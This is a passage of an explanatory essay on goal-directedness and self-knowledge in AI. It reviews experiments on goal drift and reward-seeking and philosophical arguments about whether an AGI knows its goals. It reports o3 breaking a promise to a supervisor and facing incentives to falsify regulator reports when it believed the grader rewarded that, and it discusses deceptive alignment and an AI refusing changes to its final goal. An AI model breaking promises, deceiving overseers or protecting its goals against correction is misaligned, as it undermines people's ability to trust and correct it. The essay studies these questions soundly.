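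It also matters whether the forecast is about every AGI or only some. If ten developers each build an AGI, and each independently has an 80% chance of avoiding dangerous standing goals, the chance that all ten avoid them is only about 11%. One safe design would refute the claim that every AGI must have such goals, but it wouldn't rule out a catastrophe, since a single dangerous system may be enough to cause one.

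Forecasts of this kind can change with prices, laws and new designs. If a predictor inside a well-guarded program could do research as cheaply as an agent, fewer laboratories would have a reason to build research agents, though people might still pay for agents that book their flights.

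## What tests of goal pursuit in language models have found

Most experiments on goals in language models begin by giving the model a goal, so they mainly show how well it pursues an assigned one. A few look for that goal inside the model. Standing goals that a model picked up in training are harder to test for, but a method from 2026 has had some success.

### Trying hard enough

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, which scores how well a goal predicts behaviour, doesn't separate the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to, by defining goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure is

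$$GD = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}},$$

where each $R$ is an average score on the task: the model's own, the score from random choices, and the score the model would get if it fully used its abilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random choices give 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and the model averages 17 cm, it scores two-thirds. A model that measures badly can still score 1 by doing as well as its measuring allows.

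To estimate $R_{\text{full}}$, Everitt and colleagues tested each model on the parts of a task separately and simulated what it could achieve by combining them. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a text-based world with three to five blocks. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. For a block 10 cm high, the typical error is 1 cm, and averaging 25 measurements reduces it to 0.2 cm.

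Every model took fewer measurements when finding a block's height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got 10.17 cm for one and 10.29 cm for another. It wrote that it should probably measure again, but built poorly matched towers without doing so. Even the best models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, seemed to fall slightly short on tasks that involved measuring. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" reduced the shortfall but didn't eliminate it.

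The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model. But the tasks measured how hard each model worked at goals given in the prompt. As they point out, a low score may even be due to another goal, because developers often train models to keep answers short.

### Thirty quarters at Apex Capital

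These tasks were short, and nothing in them drew the model away from its goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, used a longer task with pressure to change goals. They made each model a portfolio manager at a fictional firm, Apex Capital. In the system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start, they told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model received news articles and stakeholder emails favouring the opposite goal, but no orders to change.

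To score goal drift, Arike and colleagues compared the share of the available budget that went into suitable stocks with the share in a run without pressure:

$$\text{drift} = \max(0,\ \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{pressure}}).$$

If a model puts 80% of its budget into suitable stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. The four models tested drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 with a plain prompt to maximise profits, and by 0.25 to 0.37 with a plain prompt to minimise emissions. Drift fell sharply when the prompt added that this was the model's "one and only goal".

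In a harder version, Arike and colleagues told the model to pursue profits first, as a means to cutting emissions later, and to switch once the fund had met a target. This time, they also counted failures to sell high-emission stocks after the switch as drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of seeking profit. After 64 quarters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still showed no drift in what it bought and very little in what it failed to sell.

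At the end of each run, Arike and colleagues asked the model what its goal was and had another language model classify the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated the wrong goal, whereas GPT-4o mini did in a large majority of runs under the hardest conditions. The models that drifted most also tended to misstate their original goal. Their answers matched their behaviour, but anyone could have given the same answers by reading the record of their trades.

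To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token (a fragment of text), and most models drifted much less. When they instead replaced the model's own earlier replies with a nonsense sentence, models drifted more as the number of these replies grew. This suggests that drift comes mainly from continuing a pattern in the conversation, not from distance from the original instruction, though most of the correlations behind this weren't statistically significant. If it is right, a drifting model need not have swapped one goal for another, and may be more like Rosa, who turned towards the office on her way to the beach.

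Newer models show little goal drift under the original pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the profit test with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Over 30 quarters, only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted beyond minor fluctuations.

But the newer models did worse when they took over a portfolio that GPT-4o mini had mismanaged for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before they answer usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to pursuing the right goal, and GPT-5-mini needed a prompt stating that existing holdings also counted. So when a model seems to pursue a goal poorly, the cause can also be uncertainty about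 what the instruction covers.

### When the instructions change

Menon and colleagues also had models pursue profits for 15 quarters, then edited the system prompt to ask for low emissions, without sending any message about the change, and watched ten more quarters. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, although the reasoning version of Sonnet usually did. Hardly any run ended in a compromise between the two goals.

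The models kept seeking profit after their instructions changed, which could mean they had a standing goal. They may also just have been continuing a pattern, since they could still see 15 quarters of their own profit-seeking. Menon and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had missed the change or had deliberately followed the earlier conversation. Testing for a standing goal would require starting a new conversation with no trace of the old goal and seeing whether the model still favoured profits.

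In another test, the system prompt asked for profits and the user's first message asked for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time, while the Gemini models and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently followed the user. Which assigned goal a model prioritized was a poor predictor of drift, since Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any other model outside the GPT family but drifted easily in other tests.

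Drift can also happen between the steps of a single task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. For example, in a team of AI agents, the agent that checks answers may reject some that are good enough because it puts too much weight on accepting only answers that are beyond doubt. It then pursues an instrumental goal as if it were final, though perhaps only until the task ends.

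An assigned goal can also come from another AI agent rather than a person, as it did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face that Levine describes.

### A map inside the model

These tests leave open how a model keeps track of its goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both a model's behaviour and its internal representations in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, a text version of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes.

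The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence against the model following a simple habit, such as always heading for the bottom right corner.

The model handled an instrumental goal well when a locked door blocked the way, fetching the key, opening the door and reaching the goal in every run. But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs.

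Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. We could call this a weak standing goal of collecting keys, but there's no evidence yet that the model would go after keys in other settings, or look for another way to get one if the first failed.

The researchers trained small networks called probes to work out from the model's internal activity what each square contained. The best probe was right about 70% to 75% of the time. Its best guess at the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids. Before the model had written any reasoning, another probe correctly predicted its first five moves in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. After the reasoning, the probes read the map less accurately, but their accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 42% to 66%.

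On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map that the probe recovered, so some of the model's mistakes may have come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open grid, so some of these matches would happen by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better overall than they fitted the recovered map.

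More importantly, a represented goal has to cause the system's choices, as the state that stood for Lisbon did in the booking system. To test this, Arghal and colleagues took internal activity from a run where the agent or goal was in a different place and inserted it into the model. Replacing the activity in a single layer, at the points where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer.

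Changing the model's activations in every layer at the tokens that describe the grid is close to giving the model a different grid. So the experiment confirms that the model uses the position of its goal, but it doesn't isolate an internal state that stores the goal and guides the model's moves.

### What the grader wants

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated one, scores a model's work. A model that wants to help people and a model that wants a high score will behave identically as long as the grader rewards helping. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. Their method has three steps:

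1. Generate thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, about a world where the grader rewards one thing and users (or OpenAI's leadership) want the opposite. Train a copy of the model on them.
2. Train a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
3. Give both copies the same task, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and compare what they do.

For example, the grader might reward double quotation marks in computer code while users prefer single ones. If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often a copy does $f$ when it believes that the grader $G$ wants $f$ and the other authority $D$ doesn't, the measure is

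$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

The result is positive if the model sides with the grader and negative if it sides with the other authority. Højmark and colleagues trained the model to hold these beliefs because a model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test and do whatever it thought the tester wanted.

If a model wants its grader's approval, its behaviour should change with its beliefs about what the grader approves of. The Humean account of why Rosa opened her window uses the same idea.

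Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, and it usually identified the right authority. The exception was a model trained to please users, which appeared to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tests. The researchers attributed this to weak training and to the original model's lean towards the grader.

They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more, though the increase was clear in some tests and small or uncertain in others. The results changed comparatively little between versions when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership and didn't mention the grader, so it is unlikely that the later versions were simply better at absorbing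 the documents.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping that promise and completing a coding task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
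|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A similar gap appeared in a second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports for a regulator.

This is good evidence of a standing goal. The prompt didn't ask the model to please a grader, yet the late version tried to in a range of tasks, even when it believed its developers wanted something else. But Højmark and colleagues tested mainly coding, and they warn that a model may seek reward in tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation. The results also don't show how much of the tendency would remain after safety training.

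Some evidence also comes from inside newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic that shifting Claude Fable 5's internal activity against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This comes closer to the Lisbon test than the grid experiment did, because the intervention targeted one particular representation and had an effect. But a model could use a representation of what a grader will accept without that representation being a goal. Similarly, tearing up a traveller's map would change her route to Lisbon, even though the map isn't what makes her want to go there.

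### The effect of varied training

A model may learn to please graders and not just how to do each task. *Physics of RL*, which uses a mathematical toy model, suggests that more varied training makes this reward-seeking more likely.

A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose developers divide 10,000 rounds of training equally among ten kinds of task. A trick that works for only one kind has 1,000 chances to earn reward. If there are 1,000 kinds of task, the trick has only ten chances. Working out what the grader rewards may help in every round, so it could have 10,000 chances in both cases.

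In the toy model, reward-seeking can be very rare at the start and still dominate by the end if training is varied enough.

This fits Christiano's suspicion that variety in training matters more than the length of tasks. The o3 results are compatible with that suspicion but don't test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one training run, not runs that differed in variety.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make some traits more common than others. Most arguments about how traits spread are still qualitative, and the researchers hope such measurements will make these arguments easier to compare and test.

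Training can also instil traits that developers want. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. In GPT-OSS-20B, the traits carried over to subjects outside the training, and the model better resisted prompts that gave it an adversarial persona. The results were much weaker in the other models they tried, perhaps because the researchers' training data wasn't good enough to improve those models.

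If a model keeps a trait despite a prompt that discourages it, the trait doesn't depend on that prompt and could be either a standing goal or a habit. One way to tell would be to test whether a model trained to be truthful takes extra steps, without being asked, to correct a false impression it gave by accident.

### How strong the evidence is for each kind of goal

The evidence is strongest for assigned goals. Models keep pursuing them when grids change, when doors are locked, and over years of simulated pressure, which newer models resist better. An assigned goal therefore helps predict what a model will do. But it doesn't follow that a model has a goal in everything it does. If some models bought the wrong stocks because the conversation was full of similar purchases, the best explanation is that they were continuing a pattern, not pursuing a goal. That would be a counterexample to premise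 1, unless we count continuing a pattern as a goal.

There is good evidence that language models encode the information they need to pursue a goal, including roughly where the goal is and what they will do next. There is much less evidence that a particular internal state makes a model pursue one outcome instead of another. A convincing test would replace one goal with another inside the model without changing its beliefs, and show that the model then planned sensibly for the new goal in unfamiliar situations.

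The late version of o3 provides the best evidence for a standing goal, but no other model or version showed the tendency as strongly in the promise test. The early version could also promise, plan and write code, but its beliefs about the grader affected its behavior far less. The strength of this effect therefore seems to depend on how a model is trained, and not just on its being an agent.

A model can also have the same goal across thousands of tasks without that goal concerning the distant future. If its goal is just a good grade on each task, it has no obvious reason to keep running once it has the grade. It would have a reason if its goal included good grades in future, or if it sought approval to protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish between these three cases, but Bostrom's argument about self-preservation applies much more strongly to the last two.

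## Must an intelligent agent know its own goals?

The late version of o3 seems to have wanted its grader's approval, but that doesn't mean it knew this. According to steps 4 and 5 of the original argument, a sufficiently intelligent system would know, because it would understand whatever matters to its actions, including its goals. But an agent may understand its goals in some senses of "understand" and not in others.

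### Five ways to understand a goal

In *Whether there is anything voluntary in irrational animals?*, an article of the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas says that animals have only imperfect knowledge of their ends. A dog that smells meat is aware of the meat but doesn't know it *as* an end or see how its own actions relate to that end, so it goes straight for the meat. People can have perfect knowledge of their ends. Rosa, sitting in a hot room, knows that a cool room is her goal and that opening the window is a means to it. She can therefore deliberate, and may decide to put up with the heat.

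An agent can have some parts of what Aquinas calls perfect knowledge without the others, though he presents them together. Suppose developers reward the booking system whenever a customer keeps a booking, hoping that it will learn to find flights that suit people. Instead, it acquires a standing goal of avoiding cancellations. It often recommends non-refundable fares, because people seldom cancel them. When a traveller asks why, it says, and believes, that the fare was good value.

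| What "understands its goal" can mean | Does the booking system do this? |
|---|---|
| It represents the goal | Yes. It encodes how likely a customer is to cancel each booking, and chooses accordingly |
| It knows that the goal is its own | No. It thinks it is looking for good value |
| It knows what the goal implies in new situations | Yes. When an airline introduces a fee for changes, it works out that fewer people will cancel |
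| It knows what its makers intended | Yes. It can explain that they wanted satisfied travellers |
| It endorses the goal | No. It has never considered whether avoiding cancellations is worthwhile |

An agent can also know that a goal is its own without endorsing it. *Self Knowledge and Resentment* (2021) distinguishes desires that are urges from desires that are commitments, which are things a person thinks they ought to do. Someone trying to quit smoking may be fully aware of their urge to smoke without thinking they ought to smoke.

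An AI can plan if it represents its goal and can work out what the goal implies. To protect the goal deliberately, as Bostrom expects it to, it must also know that the goal is its own. This is the most natural reading of step 5, and there are three main arguments for it.

### Knowing without looking

Rosa doesn't have to watch herself to learn that she is opening the window. Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that we know our own intentional actions in this way, and can say what we are doing without looking to see. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), anyone who acts for a reason on this view also knows an explanation of their action that cites the reason. This suggests an argument for step 5:

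1. An AGI acts intentionally.
2. Anyone who acts intentionally knows what they are doing and why.
3. The answer to "why" gives their goal.
4. So an AGI knows its goals.

Anscombe illustrates this kind of knowledge with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and lists what he buys. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, explains that if either list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, whereas the shopper corrects the basket. The shopper doesn't have to inspect the basket to know what he is shopping for, because his list helps determine what goes into it.

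This is a plausible account of how an agent knows a goal that it adopts in its own reasoning. If the booking system sends a traveller through Hamburg because it decided to, it needn't study its behaviour to know that it is doing so. But it never decided to avoid cancellations, so it would have to learn about that goal by studying its behaviour, as the detective would.

Most objections are to the second premise. Davidson imagined a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. He may be making all ten intentionally, but he knows only that he is trying to, not whether he is succeeding. Similarly, someone recovering from paralysis might clench a numb hand behind their back without being sure that it has closed. Defenders of Anscombe reply that these people intend only to try, or that the man knows he is engaged in making ten copies even if some aren't going through. *Practical Knowledge*,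 a chapter on Anscombe's book, concludes that knowing what one is doing isn't strictly necessary for doing it intentionally. These objections do little to weaken step 5, because the man with the carbon paper still knows exactly what he is trying to do.

Paul Grice objected that if we form beliefs about what we will do without enough evidence, deciding is a kind of "licensed wishful thinking". He thought we infer what we will do from the state of our will and what we know about our abilities. If Grice is right, we still need to explain how we know the state of our will, which is the subject of step 5.

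The first premise is harder to defend for an AGI. For Anscombe, an action isn't intentional if the agent doesn't know about it, which is why Rosa's finger-drumming wasn't intentional. An AGI may also do things without knowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes intentional action from merely purposeful activity, and its example of merely purposeful activity is a spider's. Most of an AGI's work might be intentional and some of it merely purposeful, like the spider's activity.

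Anscombe points out that an agent may know what it is doing under one description of an action and not under another. The booking system knows that it is buying a seat to Lisbon, but not that the same click is preventing a cancellation.

### George and the rain

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued that a rational creature with the right concepts can't be blind to its own mind. Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, quotes his definition of this blindness. A self-blind creature can think that it has a certain belief, desire or intention, but it can find out whether it does only as other people could, such as by observing its behaviour. It lacks introspection, a way of learning about one's own states that isn't available to an outside observer with the same evidence.

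Shoemaker asks us to imagine that George is self-blind but as intelligent and rational as anyone else. Byrne and Paul (2015), in *Shoemaker on self-blindness*, set out the argument roughly as follows:

1. George can see that there is something wrong with saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it is", so he avoids saying such things.
2. He can also see that he should answer "Do you believe it's raining?" in the same way as "Is it raining?"
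3. If we go on like this, we find that nothing George says or does would reveal that he is self-blind.
4. But then we couldn't be sure that we aren't all self-blind, which is absurd.
5. So George isn't self-blind after all, and nobody like him could be.

Byrne and Paul doubt that George could always hide his condition. Suppose his cat has come in soaking wet and the forecast is for rain, but George notices that he is leaving without an umbrella and carrying papers that rain would ruin. He has good evidence both that it is raining and that he doesn't believe it is, so he should be puzzled in a way that other people aren't.

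Shoemaker answers that George should consider that he has evidence of rain, which makes it likely that he believes it is raining. But to have this evidence, George must at least believe that the cat is wet. Byrne and Paul object that he can't use this fact about himself unless he already knows what he believes, and a self-blind person can't take that for granted.

They also ask why George's behaviour should convince us that he has self-knowledge, when he may have found a way to fake it. Even if he has it, he may have acquired it differently from us. People with red-green colour blindness use other cues to apply the words "red" and "green", and do it so well that nobody discovered the condition until 1798.

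Shoemaker cares how George knows his own mind, but step 5 requires only that George knows it. *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox* (2003) argues that Shoemaker conflates introspective awareness with self-knowledge. If the two differ, an AGI could be self-blind and still know its goals, perhaps by studying records of what it has done.

The argument also works less well for desires than for beliefs. George can find out whether he believes it is raining by considering whether it is raining. He might try to find out whether he wants to live in the country by considering whether living there would be good, but this works only if his desires follow his judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* describes Kate, who believes that she wants to live in the country because a friend whose insight she trusts told her so. The friend is mistaken, and Kate wants to live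 in a city. She needn't be irrational or lack any concepts to make this mistake.

A goal acquired in training may be just as independent of the system's judgments. The booking system could correctly judge that satisfying travellers matters more than avoiding cancellations, then wrongly conclude that satisfying travellers is its goal.

Parrott argues that even if self-blindness is impossible, a mental state and the belief that one has it can be separate, so ignorance and error are still possible. A creature that can introspect may still overlook a particular desire. Showing that an AGI could not be ignorant of *all* its goals therefore wouldn't show that it knows each of them.

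Shoemaker also argued that we can't revise our beliefs rationally unless we know we have them. He thought an inconsistent set of propositions is a problem only for someone who is aware of believing them. Fricke, in *Reasoning and self-Knowledge*, argues that this is mistaken. We do seem able to revise beliefs by thinking only about the world. If Rosa thinks her train leaves on Thursday and sees "Friday" on her ticket, she can work out which is right by thinking about trains. Similarly, the booking system can balance price against speed by comparing flights, without any beliefs about its own goals.

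### A world model that includes the agent

The third argument is about prediction. An agent is part of the world, and its actions can greatly affect what happens next, so an accurate world model should include the agent and the goals that explain its behaviour. For example, a system planning a two-month project has to predict what it will be doing in week six.

The theorem that general agents must have world models concerns how the environment responds to an agent's actions, not why the agent chooses them, so it doesn't establish that an intelligent agent must know its own goals. Ngo's self-awareness condition doesn't require an agent to know its goals either.

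An agent can also predict its own behaviour without knowing the goal behind it. Rosa may know that she always spends an hour in a bookshop, and plan her afternoon around this, without knowing why she stays so long. The booking system might predict just as well that it will recommend non-refundable fares, without knowing why it does so.

Predictions like these are most likely to fail in new situations. If airlines made every fare refundable, the system couldn't predict its recommendations from its old habit, but it could predict them if it knew that it avoids cancellations. So an agent that does long and varied work has a good reason to learn its goals, as Omohundro thought, though it may not succeed.

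*Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* (Botelho, Nunes and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that learns about its goals by observing itself. It starts with no information about its goals or abilities. Its sensors record facts about each state of the world, such as "A is on B", and each action it takes, such as moving A. From these records, the program learns what each action requires and what it changes. It also finds a set of facts that it could be described as trying to bring about, and uses this goal to explain its earlier actions.

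But Botelho and colleagues point out that a system can see itself as having goals when it has none. They distinguish systems that only interpret themselves as having goals from those that also change their behaviour to achieve them. In the first case, the goal in the system's model of itself may be only an attributed goal. Like an outside observer, the system then faces the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified, that many different goals fit the same behaviour.

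If the system then acts on the goal it attributed to its past behavior, its description of itself becomes true, even if it was false before.

### Stockings and photographs

We can test the link between intelligence and self-knowledge by studying people, who are intelligent and can tell us what they think they were doing. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed many experiments on how well people explain their own behaviour. In one of their own experiments, they laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 people which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everybody denied that it could have influenced them.

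In another experiment, people memorised pairs of words before answering questions that seemed unrelated. Some learned "ocean–moon", which was meant to make them more likely to say "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Across eight such questions, learning the related words raised the rate of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. People tended to give other reasons for their answers, such as that Tide was the best-known brand.

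Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their behaviour, they often rely on plausible theories about what causes such behaviour. In several experiments, people who had only heard a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as those who had been in it.

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues tested whether people notice when they are explaining a choice they didn't make. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. In some trials, the experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of these trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most about a quarter if we include those they said afterwards they had suspected. Many gave reasons for preferring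 the face they had turned down, including one man who said he liked earrings, though the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks we always learn about our own beliefs, desires and decisions by interpretation, using the same ability we use to understand other people. We usually understand ourselves better than we understand others because we have more evidence, including our inner speech, mental images and feelings. One of his examples comes from patients whose surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. When experimenters flash the word "Walk!" so that only the half that can't speak sees it, a patient may get up and, if asked why, say that he is going to fetch a Coke, without realising that he is guessing.

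The experiments are weaker evidence about goals than they first seem. The shoppers knew they were trying to find the best stockings. They didn't know that the stockings' position influenced their choice, but nobody thinks choosing from the right was their goal. A preference between two strangers' faces is also slight enough to forget. And people could sometimes invent explanations and at other times know their minds directly. Carruthers can reply that the patient is just as confident as anyone else, so feeling that we know our reasons directly isn't good evidence that we do.

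Even so, people who can do the full range of human cognitive work are sometimes wrong about what they want or why they act, as Kate is. Since AGI is defined by the ability to do that work, an AGI doesn't have to know all of its goals.

### Whether more intelligence would help

A defender of step 5 could reply that "sufficiently intelligent" means much more intelligent than people. If Carruthers is right, this extra intelligence would make an agent better at interpreting itself without giving it any more direct access to its goals.

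Better interpretation could still achieve a lot. Suppose the booking system tests two accounts of itself, that it looks for good value and that it avoids cancellations, against 1,000 past bookings. In 950 cases, both accounts correctly predict the fare it recommended. In the other 50, they disagree, and the system recommended the fare that customers were least likely to cancel 48 times and the best-value fare twice. A careless interpreter might notice that "good value" fits 952 of the bookings and stop there. A more intelligent one would look at the 50 cases where the accounts disagree and conclude that the system mostly avoids cancellations.

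If the two accounts had agreed about every booking, even a very intelligent system couldn't have used these records to tell which was correct. It would have to try new situations or look inside itself. An AI may be able to do this in ways that people can't, for instance by running copies of itself through invented cases or by changing its own internal states and observing the effects. Developers could run the same tests, so this wouldn't be introspection, but it might work better than introspection does in people.

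A highly intelligent system could probably learn a lot about its goals if it had the right access and some reason to investigate. But it would also be better at inventing explanations, so if it believed a mistaken account of itself, it might defend that account very convincingly.

### Knowing what people want

Some people find it reassuring that an AGI would understand what *we* want. They argue that any AI capable of causing a disaster would be smart enough to know that we don't want one, so we could just tell it to do what we mean.

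The usual objection is that an AI could be like a genie that understands a wish better than the person who made it, but doesn't care about granting it as intended. In the loop of actor, model and critic, knowledge of people's wishes belongs to the model, and the critic may score plans by a different standard. For example, the booking system can predict that a traveller will regret buying a non-refundable ticket and still recommend it.

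Perhaps developers could give the AI the goal of doing what we mean. People who use the genie argument reply that this is the difficult part. Developers have to instil the goal while the AI is too limited to understand it properly. By the time it does understand, it may already have a different goal and see no reason to replace it. Developers also can't ask the finished superintelligence how to build its early version.

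This reply fits a program that improves itself after people write its goals by hand. It fits language models less well, because they learn a great deal about what people mean from ordinary text before developers train them to follow instructions. That training can then build on what they have learned. Optimists add that current models understand our instructions and mostly follow them as we intend.

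But this success comes from training models to act on what they understand, so it doesn't show that understanding is enough, and the late version of o3 suggests that it isn't.

### Pretending to share a goal

A model that wants one thing and knows that its developers want another might pretend to share their goal. In what researchers call deceptive alignment, a model cooperates during training so that it can pursue its own goal later, when people are no longer in a position to correct it. One argument puts the chance of this happening by default in transformative AI at less than 1%. It begins with four things that such a model would need:

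- goals about the outside world
- goals that extend beyond the current round of training
- an understanding of the goal that its developers are trying to instil
- the knowledge that it is in training, and that its behaviour there affects what it will become

The order in which these appear is crucial. Suppose the booking system is trying to do what its developers want, which is to satisfy travellers, but wrongly believes that everyone likes early flights. It can't be pretending, because as far as it knows, its goal and theirs are the same. It will recommend early flights openly and get low scores, and training will correct it.

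Now suppose the system wants to avoid cancellations and has a *separate* idea of what its developers want. It can act on this idea whenever they score it, so its own goal doesn't lower its scores and training may not change that goal.

According to the argument, language models are likely to be in the first situation. They understand instructions and ordinary ethics before they have goals of their own, and long-term goals are hard to train, so training should attach their goals to concepts they already have.

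This is a good reason to think deceptive alignment is less likely than if models acquired goals first, but it doesn't justify a figure as low as 1%. Training can correct a rival goal only if it includes enough cases where the rival leads to worse scores, and understanding the intended goal early doesn't ensure that the model will adopt it. o3 leaned more towards its grader as training went on, although it could presumably understand what developers want from the start. The argument sets aside models that seek reward directly, so o3 isn't a counterexample to its conclusion, but it casts doubt on this part of the reasoning.

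Deceptive alignment also gives us a reason to hope that an AI won't understand its goals, which is the opposite of the usual hope. The booking system that sincerely believes it is looking for good value doesn't know its real goal, so it can't deliberately hide that goal or warn anyone about it. If it discovers the goal, it will be able to do either.

### Reinterpreting a goal

Some AI safety researchers expect an AGI built from a language model to think about its goals sooner or later, and perhaps to interpret them differently as a result. They imagine a helpful, well-meaning assistant that carries out long projects and remembers some of its conclusions. It often asks what a task is for, because it would waste effort if it misunderstood the larger aim. One day it asks why it follows users' instructions. It can't look up the answer, because this tendency is implicit in its trained parameters.

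The assistant might decide to carry on as before. It might instead conclude that it really follows instructions in order to help people, and should therefore refuse some of them. Or it might consider how its principles would apply if it ran the world, a situation far from anything in its training, and reach a conclusion its developers never anticipated. These researchers don't claim to know which is most likely.

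One objection is that thinking about a deeply ingrained goal needn't change it. We can ask whether we want to get thirsty, but we can't decide to stop getting thirsty. The reply is that hunger strikers still feel hungry but refuse food for a cause they have thought about. Even if reasoning can't remove a drive, it can lead someone to act against it.

It isn't always clear whether the goal has changed or only the agent's beliefs about it. If the booking system discovers that it has been avoiding cancellations and carries on as before, only its beliefs have changed. If it rejects that aim and starts recommending refundable fares, what it pursues has changed too, but it may have changed course to serve a goal it had all along, satisfying travellers.

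### Whether an AI could change its final goal

In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig makes the stronger claim that an AGI could decide for itself which goals or principles to act on, because it may come to modify its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. Philosophers more often mean this by "autonomous", whereas engineers usually mean that a machine can operate without human guidance.

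The standard reply is that changing a final goal defeats it. Suppose an AI's only final goal is to prove theorems. It expects to prove 1,000 more if it keeps this goal, and 10 if it replaces the goal with composing music. It has to judge the change by the goal it has now, so it will refuse, however highly its later self would value the music. It might agree if someone offered to prove 2,000 theorems in exchange, but only because the change would then serve its current goal.

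This reasoning is sound for the AI in the example. Totschnig objects that the general claim depends on questionable assumptions about goals and values. One of them could fail if, for example, a woman whose final goal is to please the gods comes to believe that there are none. She can't carry on with the same goal or decide what to do next by asking what would please them. She might devote herself to the people she used to help in their name, or give up the whole project.

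If final goals can change, intelligent agents might reason their way to the same one. Some people think this could happen because good reasoners dislike arbitrary goals. But an agent could accept that its goal is arbitrary and see no reason to give it up, just as someone could accept that their fondness for tomato soup is arbitrary and keep eating it.

The standard reply also covers only changes that an agent makes deliberately, and it assumes that the agent knows its final goal. The booking system believes its goal is to find good value, but its real goal is to avoid cancellations. If it tried to protect its goals from change, it might protect only the goal of finding good value, and the next round of training could still change the real one.

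## How well language models know their own goals

Researchers can test real language models for the kind of mistake made by the imaginary booking system, which avoids cancellations but believes it looks for good value. They train a preference or habit into a model, so they know the right answer when they ask the model about itself.

### What a correct answer can hide

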